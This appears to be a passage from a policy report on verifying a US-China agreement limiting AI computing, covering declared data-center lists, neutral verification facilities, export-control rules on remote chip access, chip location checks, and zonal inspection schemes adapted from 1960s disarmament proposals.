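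A list of data centers would be harder to police than a list of missile bases. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so once the parties had destroyed their stocks, one missile photographed anywhere would have proved a violation. An AI agreement with a short list would leave many smaller clusters legal, so a picture of an unlisted data center would not prove a violation until someone established how many chips were inside. The use of a listed site is also ambiguous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use.

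The INF inspectors worked for the two governments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found this arrangement to be the norm in bilateral treaties, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties to bilateral treaties inspect each other in 95 percent of cases, and an international organization provides the inspectors in only 4.9 percent. In multilateral treaties, that second figure rises to 47.4 percent. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of coordinating so many mutual inspections. If every one of *n* states inspects all the others, they have to make *n*(*n* − 1) inspection arrangements, which is 2 for two states, 20 for five, and 380 for twenty. A common inspectorate avoids this, and its findings would be harder for a government to dismiss as politically motivated.

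These percentages cannot show that the number of parties determined who did the inspecting. The four bilateral treaties named in the analysis were all between Washington and Moscow, and all dealt with missiles or missile defenses. Who the two parties were, or what they were negotiating about, may matter more than the fact that there were only two. The 99 mechanisms come from only 33 treaties, so they do not represent 99 separate decisions, and a database of agreements omits negotiations that collapsed because nobody could agree on inspectors. The figures also do not measure which inspectors catch more violations. Still, they make it reasonable to expect that a US-China list would begin with each government's officials visiting the other's sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, however, prefer a new multilateral inspectorate that would make routine visits only to top-tier facilities.

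### Where a jointly trusted data center could stand

Whoever employs the inspectors, much of the evidence they need is in the models, code and data that a data center's owner most wants to protect. Harack and colleagues propose doing the most sensitive checks in a separate, neutral data center that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. Its computers could examine each country's secrets without giving the other access to them.

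Suppose the United States has to show China that a training run followed the rules. During the run, in an American data center, either the chips or special devices in the network produce cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix the code, data and model without revealing them, so files substituted later would not match. The United States then sends the encrypted files to the neutral building. A computer there compares them with the commitments, runs tests whose content China can keep secret, and releases only the results. Lawfare describes the general principle that one party can run agreed code on its private data, and the other can be certain that the result is valid without seeing the data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without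 revealing anything about a model's internal numbers or its data.

Inspectors would still have to visit the listed sites, because a commitment is of little use if the owner can bypass the device that makes it. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that the parties inspect the hardware in every relevant data center and monitor it continuously afterwards. They think governments may be able to verify rules on data center computing within a few years if they make a serious effort. But they say a realistic plan for the neutral data center still needs research.

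The location of such hardware can also affect how states judge the possibility that a party will leave the agreement. If the building were in Nevada, American troops could surround it the day the treaty collapsed, with whatever China had submitted still inside. A building in Sichuan would put American models at the same risk.

A third country would treat both sides alike, but its government would have physical control over the most valuable files of two much stronger states, and either could pressure it. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have close ties with both powers, but all three signed the American-led declaration in November, which may make them less acceptable to Beijing. Switzerland and Brazil did not sign, but either would still have to persuade each power that it would never seize the building or let the other power in.

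Two buildings, one in each country, might be easier to agree on. American files would go to the building in the United States and Chinese files to the one in China, and inspectors from the other side would live at each, as they did at Votkinsk. If the agreement broke down, the host could seize only its own secrets and whatever tests the other side had brought. But the host would have the best opportunity to tamper with the machines and the strongest motive, because the machines would be used to judge its own compliance. Resident inspectors would have to watch the equipment day and night, and they would need the right to remove randomly chosen machines for examination. Small buildings would help, because a single hall is easier to guard jointly than a campus. Baker and colleagues suggest small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure.

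The choice between a third country and two home sites depends on whether governments fear the theft of their models more than a false result. Given the fears of espionage that Belfield describes, the United States and its allies would probably worry more about theft, which favors keeping each country's files at home.

### When a party writes its own list

The main objection to a declared list is that the party being inspected writes it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) raises the same problem with AI companies. Rules in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, but these reports do not replace external oversight.

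Baker describes how the IAEA's earlier nuclear inspection system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In every case the weapon program was exposed or ended before it produced a bomb, but Iraq nearly succeeded despite inspections. Governments responded with Additional Protocols, under which states also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear sites, and the IAEA faces much lower political barriers to investigating suspicious sites. National intelligence agencies also volunteer tips on where to look. An AI agreement could include similar powers from the start, even if the parties expected to use them rarely.

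Inspectors could also compare the list with records kept by others. Belfield suggests a registry of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Suppose the registry shows that a country has received 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but its declared data centers hold 2 million. The other 300,000 could be in a secret cluster or in hundreds of small sites that the agreement exempts. A narrow boundary therefore makes the comparison less useful, because a government can claim that its hidden chips are at exempt sites. The parties could reduce this problem by reporting the total number of chips at exempt sites without giving their addresses. The registry would also miss the chips that China makes for itself unless Chinese manufacturers reported too.

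Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing activity should trigger some inspections automatically, without any government having to make an accusation. The patterns would be found in data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Their reason is that states have historically not requested formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. Automatic inspections might also help in a two-party agreement, since neither government would have to treat a visit as an insult. But the parties would first have to agree on what counts as unusual, and each would want a definition that triggered few visits to its own territory.

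Belfield also relies on incentives. Only countries that his agency found compliant could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive, a government that lost access after submitting a false list would quickly fall behind. The threat is strongest against countries that import all their advanced chips, since a country that could make its own would have less to lose by leaving a site off the list.

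## Following the company, the cloud customer or the chip instead of the territory

Cutting off a country's chip imports hurts its companies less if they can rent chips abroad. A company in Shanghai can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia, and only data has to cross the Chinese border. If the United States and China agreed to inspect only sites on their own soil, the Malaysian data center would fall outside the agreement, even if its owner were American and its customer Chinese.

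The alternative is to set the regime's scope by who controls the computing rather than where it takes place. A home state can, without anyone's permission, order its companies to produce records or stop a computing job in any country. Two governments could therefore regulate computing in dozens of countries without negotiating with any of them.

Cloud region ownership suggests how far such an agreement might reach. For *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu searched the customer websites of nine large cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, and found regions that offered AI chips in just over 30 countries. According to the counts The New York Times published from this research in June 2025, American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. An agreement covering every region run by an American or Chinese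 company would include 126 of the 132, or 95 percent, regardless of the country they were in.

That percentage warrants some caution because six of the nine providers surveyed were American or Chinese, and the survey counted regions, which may each hold a few hundred chips or many thousands. It also left out clusters that AI developers and governments keep for their own use. Still, a rule based on ownership would reach many places that a rule based on American and Chinese territory would miss.

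Such a rule could depend on where a company has its headquarters, where it sells its models, which state supervises it, or which chips it uses. Governments have already tried the first two.

### Headquarters and the American chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has followed companies across borders for several years. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion rule), published in January 2025, combined country groups with a test of nationality. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the three groups. Buyers in 18 allied countries could receive unlimited numbers of advanced chips. BIS would normally refuse exports to Macau and to 23 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million units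 of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the allocation came to roughly 50,000 H100s.

Under the rule, the location of the buyer's headquarters took priority over the location of the chips. A German company could have bought chips freely for a data center in Frankfurt, while a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same city would normally have been refused. For cloud customers, BIS treated the trained model as the export, not the rental of the chips. BIS (2025) warned cloud providers to be careful when they helped train a controlled model for a company based outside the allied group, because the customer might move the finished model to a country where it needed a license.

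The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. It stopped enforcing the new requirements but left them in the regulations, as Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted, and companies became unsure what still applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance clarifying that exporters needed a license to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, even if the company itself was elsewhere. BIS (2026) added that legitimate data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

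The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* presented the guidance as a shift from the delivery address to the parent company's nationality. According to Quartz (2026), a BIS spokesperson said the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig likewise traces the requirement to a rule of November 2023. Yet for about a year, some companies seem to have acted as though the requirement had lapsed. Companies could treat an international boundary based on headquarters the same way if the parties didn't keep enforcing it.

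The test can also produce odd results. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allowed case-by-case approval of Nvidia's H200 chips for users in China, but kept the presumption against selling them to Chinese companies elsewhere. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting an H200 for use in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. The exporter also had to list remote users from China and seven other places.

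None of this prevented a Chinese company from renting someone else's chips. The bureau addressed that with a rule it released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion rule.

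The November rule has a territorial part and a worldwide part. The territorial part now requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's short announcement does not name these countries, but two law firms' analyses of the rule's text, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), list the same five. An advance press report had also included Norway and South Africa, but the rule does not. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

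Final recipients and users are exempt from these country licenses if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that these exempt companies must report every month. An American company in Malaysia can therefore import chips without a license, but a Malaysian-owned data center there needs one.

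The worldwide part concerns the cloud customer. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center anywhere that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing (about 760 H100-equivalents) to companies from China or the other listed places. Sites that pool their resources count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked buildings. The exemption for American companies in the five countries doesn't lift this limit.

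At 40 percent of rated speed, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest runs of 2024 were bigger than that. They could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most MIRI's draft would ever permit, in about 39 days. The American limit is therefore strict enough to hinder frontier training but far looser than MIRI's limit of sixteen chips.

The rule can also apply when the immediate customer is working for someone else. If a company in Singapore rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese firm, Holland & Knight explain that this can count as computing "for" the Chinese firm, and that the exporter must ask what checks the data center makes on its customers and who controls them. If the data center will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. A data center also needs permission if it later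 starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

This amounts to a verification system with few inspectors. The chip supplier questions the data center, the data center questions its customer, and each has a commercial reason to keep good records. An international agreement could use the same chain. Each party would report every large cluster that its companies own or rent, at home or abroad, and the other party would check these reports against records from suppliers and cloud providers.

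But the chain relies on companies identifying the real customer, and ownership is easier to disguise than a building full of chips. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore that runs data centers in Malaysia and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed has come under American scrutiny and denies diverting chips to China. Investigators would need contracts, payment records and access logs to establish who used the chips, because the locations of the company's headquarters and data centers don't show this.

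The American rules also depend on leverage that an agreement between equals would lack. They reach foreign data centers because the chips contain American technology, so they weaken wherever Chinese chips can replace American ones. Chinese officials also cannot use them to examine American companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, CNA reported. In 2025 China had responded to an American rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments later shelved their measures. China might accept a headquarters test in a treaty if it applied equally to American companies, but it has good reason to resist one that the United States writes and enforces alone.

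According to Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis. The November rule is still based on the export or transfer of chips, so it controls renting indirectly.

### The market where a company sells its models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates foreign developers in a different way. Under Article 2, it applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It can also apply to a foreign provider or user of an AI system if people in the EU use the system's output. A Californian company that trains a model in Texas has to comply if it sells the model in France.

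The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk, which Article 51 presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 92, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may evaluate a model when the provider's documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

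The Commission can test a model without visiting the country where the company trained it, which is a great advantage for verification. Testing can reveal the model's capabilities, but not necessarily how many chips trained it or whether the company has a more dangerous model elsewhere. Article 92 does not give the Commission the right to enter a data center abroad.

Europe's authority also depends on the company wanting European customers. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and it excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. The EU rule would therefore work well for commercial products but poorly for a secret project never meant for sale. A developer that kept its most capable model for internal research might stay outside the Act just when an international agreement would most need to cover it.

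### Certifying the state that supervises the companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager and his co-authors, proposes the plan to certify whole jurisdictions that Belfield contrasts with his own. An International AI Organization would check whether a country's laws and regulators met agreed standards for civilian AI, and the country would then supervise its own companies. Governments would enforce certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to those jurisdictions.

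The proposal borrows from institutions that already judge states in this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments supervise air safety, and the United States can restrict flights by airlines from countries whose supervision falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. Banks are then more cautious about business with those countries, which gives even governments that resent the list a reason to improve their controls.

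Certification would suit countries that refuse to let foreigners examine their companies' code. It would also scale well, because an organization could assess 60 regulators instead of inspecting every data center in 60 countries. But the regulators would need competent staff and real independence. A country with a good inspection law could be certified while its intelligence service ran an undeclared cluster. Certification would be even less useful to a rival that distrusted the regulator itself. The proposal also leaves out military AI.

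Import bans would have to be precise as well. A car might contain thousands of parts, and an uncertified model might have helped design one of them. Customs officers could not tell this by inspecting the car, so they would have to rely on suppliers' declarations. The organization would also have to decide which regulator was responsible when a company in certified Germany used cloud computing to train a model in an uncertified country. It could require the home regulator to supervise its companies' computing abroad, which would add a headquarters test to the certificate.

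The November rule already contains a small American version of the idea. When BIS reviews license applications for the five countries, it considers how effective their own export controls are and how well they cooperate on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable. Washington may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Under this rule one powerful government grants the approval, while Trager and his co-authors would have an international organization do it. Other countries would accept that more easily, but the organization would have trouble refusing a certificate to the United States or China.

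### What a chip can reveal about its location

Location verification would follow the chip itself. In one common design, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Data moves through fiber-optic cable at about two-thirds of that speed, so the practical limit is about 1,000 kilometers.

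Suppose an exporter has sold a chip for use in Kuala Lumpur. If a server there receives the chip's signed reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. The method would be much worse at distinguishing Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor across the strait, because a slight network delay could affect the reply time more than the distance does. It would also fail if someone extracted the chip's secret signing key and used it in another machine.

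American law has moved slowly on verifying where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, objecting to compulsory mechanisms that it called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA 2026). None of the main changes that Holland & Knight lists in the November rule requires chips to report their location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software for its customers. The Tech Portal also mentions reports that American authorities hid trackers in some shipments to catch diversion.

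An international agreement could require the function in every new chip, but each side would want to know that the other could not use it to spy or to switch chips off. China's internet regulator showed this concern in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip after American lawmakers had called for tracking. Both governments would probably need to examine the design and help run the servers.

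Even reliable location data wouldn't identify who is using a chip. A chip can stay for years in the Malaysian building its exporter named while a different customer logs in every month. Location verification would help inspectors find missing chips, and the November rule's customer checks deal with chips that never moved, so a boundary that follows computing across borders would need both.

### Getting permission from the country with the building

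All these arrangements give governments some authority over foreign computing, but none lets them send officials into another country whenever they like. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission.

BIS has long dealt with the difference between penalizing a foreign company and inspecting it. Its officials conduct end-use checks, visits to see whether foreign buyers are using American goods as they promised. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls On China* (2022) described reports that the Chinese government persistently refused to schedule these checks on time. BIS responded by penalizing the buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) explained that if a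 host government's continued lack of cooperation prevented a check, BIS could put the company on the Entity List and restrict its purchases of American goods. The policy gives companies a reason to lobby for access, but it also penalizes honest companies for their government's refusal, and imposing the penalty still leaves the site uninspected.

The EU has written the need for consent into law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to the EU's financial sector since January 2025, puts the technology companies that banks depend on under EU oversight. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft were among the first that supervisors designated as critical. Under Article 36, the lead overseer, one of the EU's financial supervisory authorities, may inspect a provider's premises outside the EU if oversight work inside the EU isn't enough. The inspection must be necessary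 and directly related to services for European financial firms. The provider must also consent, and the host country's authority must have received official notice and raised no objection.

If either refuses, the overseer has to rely on the facts and documents it already has and account for its lack of access in its recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can require banks to suspend or stop using a service. DORA also bars European financial firms from using a critical foreign provider unless it sets up a subsidiary in the EU, which gives supervisors a company under EU jurisdiction. This is probably the most realistic model for following a company abroad, because the EU can put strong pressure on the provider while recognizing that another country has jurisdiction over the building.

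DORA works best when the provider wants to keep its customers and the host country has little to hide. Inspecting an AI cluster could be much harder, particularly if its work is secret. A host might object because its own agencies use the same cloud region, even if it cares little about the model under investigation.

The United States and the Soviet Union obtained host countries' consent to INF Treaty inspections in advance. The United States had missile sites in several NATO countries that were not parties to the treaty. Three days after signing it in December 1987, the United States concluded an agreement with Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany that allowed Soviet inspections on their territory. The Soviet Union made similar arrangements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet inspectors could therefore visit Greenham Common, an air base in England.

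A US-China agreement could likewise ask countries with American or Chinese data centers to admit inspectors, but there would be more of these hosts, and they would be less closely tied to either side. The countries that hosted missiles covered by the INF Treaty belonged to NATO or the Warsaw Pact and had a small number of known missile sites. More than 30 countries have cloud regions with AI chips, and the buildings may also hold hospital records, bank accounts and the host government's email, so a country such as Malaysia or Brazil would have much more to negotiate than inspectors' points of entry.

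Access to chips might persuade them. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study of American technology deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) reported that the United States was expected to demand logs, audits and inspection rights in return for export licenses. A preliminary agreement would reportedly let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 400,000 for American companies operating there and 100,000 for G42, the country's leading AI company. A territorial boundary would assign all the chips to the Emirates, but a boundary based on the operator's headquarters would assign about four-fifths of them to the United States.

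One Emirati project shows how narrow an ownership-based arrangement can be. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an agreement on security and export controls with input from both governments. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and disputes can go to arbitration in London. Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's data centers. Chavez finds that the agreement appears to cover only that cloud, so G42's other projects in the same buildings could lie outside it. An inspector might then have no right to examine those projects. Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE, a planned 10-square-mile AI campus, or for the two Saudi projects he studied.

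Washington has since made a company's nationality even more important in the Emirates. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* describes a July 2026 rule that lets approved Emirati and American organizations receive advanced chips without individual licenses. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, are approved for 270 days, until about April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list of approved organizations. If G42 did become American for this purpose, a regime that classifies chips by their owner's headquarters could reclassify G42's chips from Emirati to American while they stayed in Abu Dhabi.

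The Gulf deals would also need major changes before they could support mutual verification. The expected license terms bar Chinese technology and personnel from the sites. They would admit American inspectors but not Chinese ones, so China would have to rely on information from its main rival. The hosts would have to agree to admit inspectors from both countries, and the United States would have to relax a restriction designed partly to prevent Chinese espionage. Inspectors from a third country might be easier to accept, but China could hardly treat an American company's private compliance committee as an independent check.

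Some host countries may prefer to collect the information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia shared those figures with both Washington and Beijing, each could compare them with what the companies had reported at home. To go undetected, a false report would then have to match the host's records as well as the company's.

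This comparison would be valuable because the home state may be the government that other parties suspect of cheating. If China were hiding a military project in a Chinese company's cluster abroad, it could order the company not to cooperate. A host state that had no part in the project might be more willing to allow an inspection, so a Chinese company's cluster in Malaysia could be easier to inspect than one in China.

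The two powers could secure access for inspectors before anyone built a site by forbidding their companies to own or rent a large cluster in any country that had not agreed to inspections. Because those companies run nearly all the cloud regions that Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu counted, a government that refused would risk losing much of its supply of computing. The ban would have to apply to existing sites too, perhaps after a grace period, or companies could rush to build in countries that refused inspectors.

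## Dividing a country into zones and inspecting some of them

A government that refuses to open its whole territory might still agree to zonal inspection, in which the other side picks a few zones for inspectors to enter. Most of the territory stays closed at first, but the government cannot be sure that any particular part will stay closed.

The idea came out of a deadlock over disarmament. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the White House on science, described the deadlock in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960). The Soviet Union protected its forces partly by hiding their locations, so it seemed to want considerable disarmament before it admitted many inspectors. Western governments feared a surprise attack with hidden weapons, so they wanted nearly perfect inspection before disarming.

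In a talk in March 1961, Harvard law professor Louis Sohn proposed disarming by territory instead of by type of weapon, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*. Each country would distribute its arms over ten equal territories, and the other country would choose one of them for total disarmament under full control. Sohn said that the Soviet Union wanted inspection to grow in proportion to disarmament, so that a 10 percent cut in arms would bring 10 percent more inspection. His plan would meet that demand and give the West complete access to the tenth it had chosen.

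### The American outline of April 1962

The United States proposed a similar scheme in its outline of a treaty on general and complete disarmament, presented in Geneva on 18 April 1962. The text appears in the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962). Countries would cut their major arms by 30 percent in three years, halve what remained in the next three, and finish the reductions in a third stage.

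Most of the checking would not depend on zones. Inspectors would watch the destruction of weapons at agreed depots. Every party would declare its arms factories and test sites, and inspectors could visit them wherever they were. Zones would be used for the harder job of checking that a country had not kept more weapons than it admitted or secretly continued a banned activity.

Each country would divide all its territory into zones. At the start of each step (once a year in the first stage), it would declare the total arms, forces and restricted activities in each zone, without revealing where in the zone they were. Other parties would then choose which zones to open, and neither the inspected country nor its associates would have a say. The country would declare exact locations only after the zones had been chosen. Inspectors would search each chosen zone from the air and on the ground, and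 it would stay open to inspection while they moved on to others. By the end of the third stage, inspection would have reached the whole country.

Under Sohn's plan, the chosen territory would give up its weapons, whereas under the American outline inspectors would check what a country was still allowed to keep. Sohn also wanted the territories to be equal, while the outline required only that the zones be "appropriate" and left their number blank, to be agreed. Washington offered the arrangement as an example of what the parties might adopt.

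Stevenson sent the outline to the United Nations in November 1962 with two amendments, neither about zones (Stevenson, 1962, *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*). The outline never became a treaty, so nobody knows how well the scheme would have worked. The zones in later European arms treaties were different because negotiators fixed them on the map in advance.

### Why one side draws and the other chooses

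The rule resembles the one for two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other picks a slice. To apply it to AI chips, suppose that a country has 2 million H100-equivalents and ten zones. If the country puts 200,000 in each zone, the other side will see 10 percent of the country's capacity whichever zone it opens. If the country puts 600,000 in one zone, the other side can identify that zone from the declared totals, open it and see 30 percent.

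The same holds for any number of zones. If inspectors choose the *k* fullest of ten zones, they will see at least *k* tenths of the country's declared capacity, and exactly that much only if the zones are equal. A government that wants to reveal as little as possible therefore has a reason to make its zones equal, even if the treaty doesn't require it.

The order matters too, because the country must declare a total for every zone before it knows which one inspectors will check. The country in the earlier example imported 2.3 million H100-equivalents and declared 2 million. If it spread the other 300,000 evenly across the ten zones, each would hold 230,000 instead of the declared 200,000, and a careful count in any one of them would reveal the false declaration. To keep its declarations accurate in nine zones, it would have to hide all 300,000 in the tenth.

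Letting the other side choose the zone also allows it to act on a suspicion without announcing it. Picking zone 7 in a scheduled round need not be an accusation the way a request for a challenge inspection is. The Inspection Study Group, a panel from several US agencies that reported in secret in 1962, expected intelligence to guide inspectors toward suspicious activity as far as the protection of sources allowed. If American analysts saw a 50 percent chance that a hidden cluster was in zone 7, picking that zone would give them the same chance of reaching it, compared with 10 percent for a random pick.

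The government with better satellites and informants gains more from being free to choose which zone to inspect. It could also abuse that freedom by choosing the zone with the military bases or technology companies it most wanted to study. Selecting zones by lot would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the pressure to draw equal zones.

### The odds of opening the right zone

Suppose the side choosing has no useful intelligence and picks at random. If *v* of the *N* zones contain a violation and inspectors open *k* of them, the probability that they open at least one of the guilty zones is

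1 − C(*N* − *v*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With ten zones and a violation in one, opening a single zone finds it with probability 10 percent, and opening three finds it with probability 30 percent. With violations in three zones, there are 120 ways to open three, and 35 of these include only clean zones. The probability of finding at least one violation is 1 − 35/120, or about 71 percent.

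| Zones with a violation (of ten) | One zone opened | Three zones opened | Five zones opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 53% | 78% |
| 3 | 30% | 71% | 92% |
| 5 | 50% | 92% | over 99% |

These figures assume that inspectors find whatever is in a zone once they open it. If they overlook one violation in five, 30 percent falls to 24 percent and 71 percent falls to about 60 percent. Inspectors could easily overlook something, since a tenth of the United States or China is larger than France and Italy together. The Inspection Study Group called zonal inspection a form of sampling but did not study the statistics. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, told the White House that the group's estimate of how much inspection a zonal scheme might require was "only illustrative".

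Whether a 30 percent chance of detection is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a government would gain *G* from an undetected violation and lose *L* if caught, and the probability of detection is *p*. It gains on average by cheating when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. To deter a government that reasons this way, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain if the chance of detection is 10 percent, and about 2.3 times the gain if it is 30 percent. A 30 percent chance might satisfy two rivals who mainly want to avoid surprises, but not anyone who shares MIRI's premise.

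The table also shows that a cheater does best to keep everything in one zone. But 300,000 chips in one place are easier for satellites to find. Splitting them among small sites across the country would make them harder to spot by satellite but raise the chance that a zonal inspection finds some of them, so the two methods work better together than either does alone.

Opening zones takes time, however. If inspectors open one zone a year and each stays open, they will reach a hidden site that never moves after five or six years on average, and certainly by the tenth. If each zone closed again and every year's pick were independent, they would still have a 35 percent chance of never having entered the right zone after ten years. One zone a year would be far too slow for AI, since a large training run may take only 90 days. Inspectors who opened a new zone every month would have a 30 percent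 chance of reaching the right one during a run of that length.

### Sealing the chosen zone

The odds of detection mean little if a government can empty a zone after learning it has been chosen. The Inspection Study Group found that watching transport across zone boundaries would take by far the largest number of inspectors. It rejected guarding every zone boundary in the country as impractical because that would require too many people, and advised sealing only the zone selected for inspection.

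A square country 3,000 kilometers on each side, roughly as large as the United States or China, would have 15,000 kilometers of internal boundaries if it were divided into two columns of five zones. A zone in one of the middle rows would have 3,600 kilometers of internal boundary and another 600 along the national border. Guarding that zone's internal boundary would take about a quarter of the effort of guarding all the internal boundaries.

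That is still a very long line to guard. The group suggested planning ahead so that inspectors would arrive soon after the announcement, and halting traffic out of the zone for a few hours while aircraft checked that nothing moved. The whole inspection force could go to the boundary first and take up its regular duties later. Even then, the group expected to need many inspectors for transport. It aimed to catch enough illegal movement to deter a government from trying, not to stop every truck.

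Smaller zones would make this harder. Ten scattered zones, each covering a hundredth of the country, have the same total area as one zone covering a tenth, but if all the zones have the same shape, the ten have a combined boundary √10 (about 3.2) times as long. The advantage of small zones is political, since a government may find it easier to open several provinces briefly than a tenth of the country in one block. Later treaties instead limited the area of a single inspection.

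### How unequal zones can hide most of a country's computing

The Inspection Study Group warned that rules for designing zones would have to balance "potential gerrymandering" against the needs of efficient and secure inspection. Gerrymandering is a term from American elections, in which politicians draw voting districts to help their own party. A government could similarly draw inspection zones to its own advantage.

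Suppose the country with 2 million H100-equivalents divides its territory into ten zones of equal area. The zone around the capital contains 1.82 million, and the other nine contain 20,000 each. If the parties choose one zone by lot, there is a 90 percent chance that inspectors will see only 1 percent of the country's computing. If they choose three, there is a 70 percent chance that inspectors will see only 3 percent. The average exposure is the same as if the chips were spread evenly across the zones, because each zone chosen has a one in ten chance of being the one with 91 percent of the chips. A treaty that promised inspectors a tenth of capacity on average would therefore permit this division.

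If the other side can choose freely, it will open the zone around the capital, and the trick will backfire. Declaring 200,000 chips in every zone wouldn't help the country either, because inspectors who opened any of the other nine would find 180,000 missing.

The side choosing which zones to inspect has to be unpredictable. If it always inspects the zone with the highest declared total, the other government can hide an undeclared cluster in the zone with the lowest. The parties could agree that the choosing side would select some zones freely and draw lots for the rest.

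A government could also draw a zone boundary through the middle of a site. In the earlier example, a cloud region has four linked buildings with 6,000 H100-equivalents each, and the agreement covers clusters above 10,000. If each building were in a different zone, inspectors who inspected one zone would find 6,000 H100-equivalents and no violation. The agreement would have to forbid zone boundaries that divide a cluster, or let inspectors follow the cables into the next zone.

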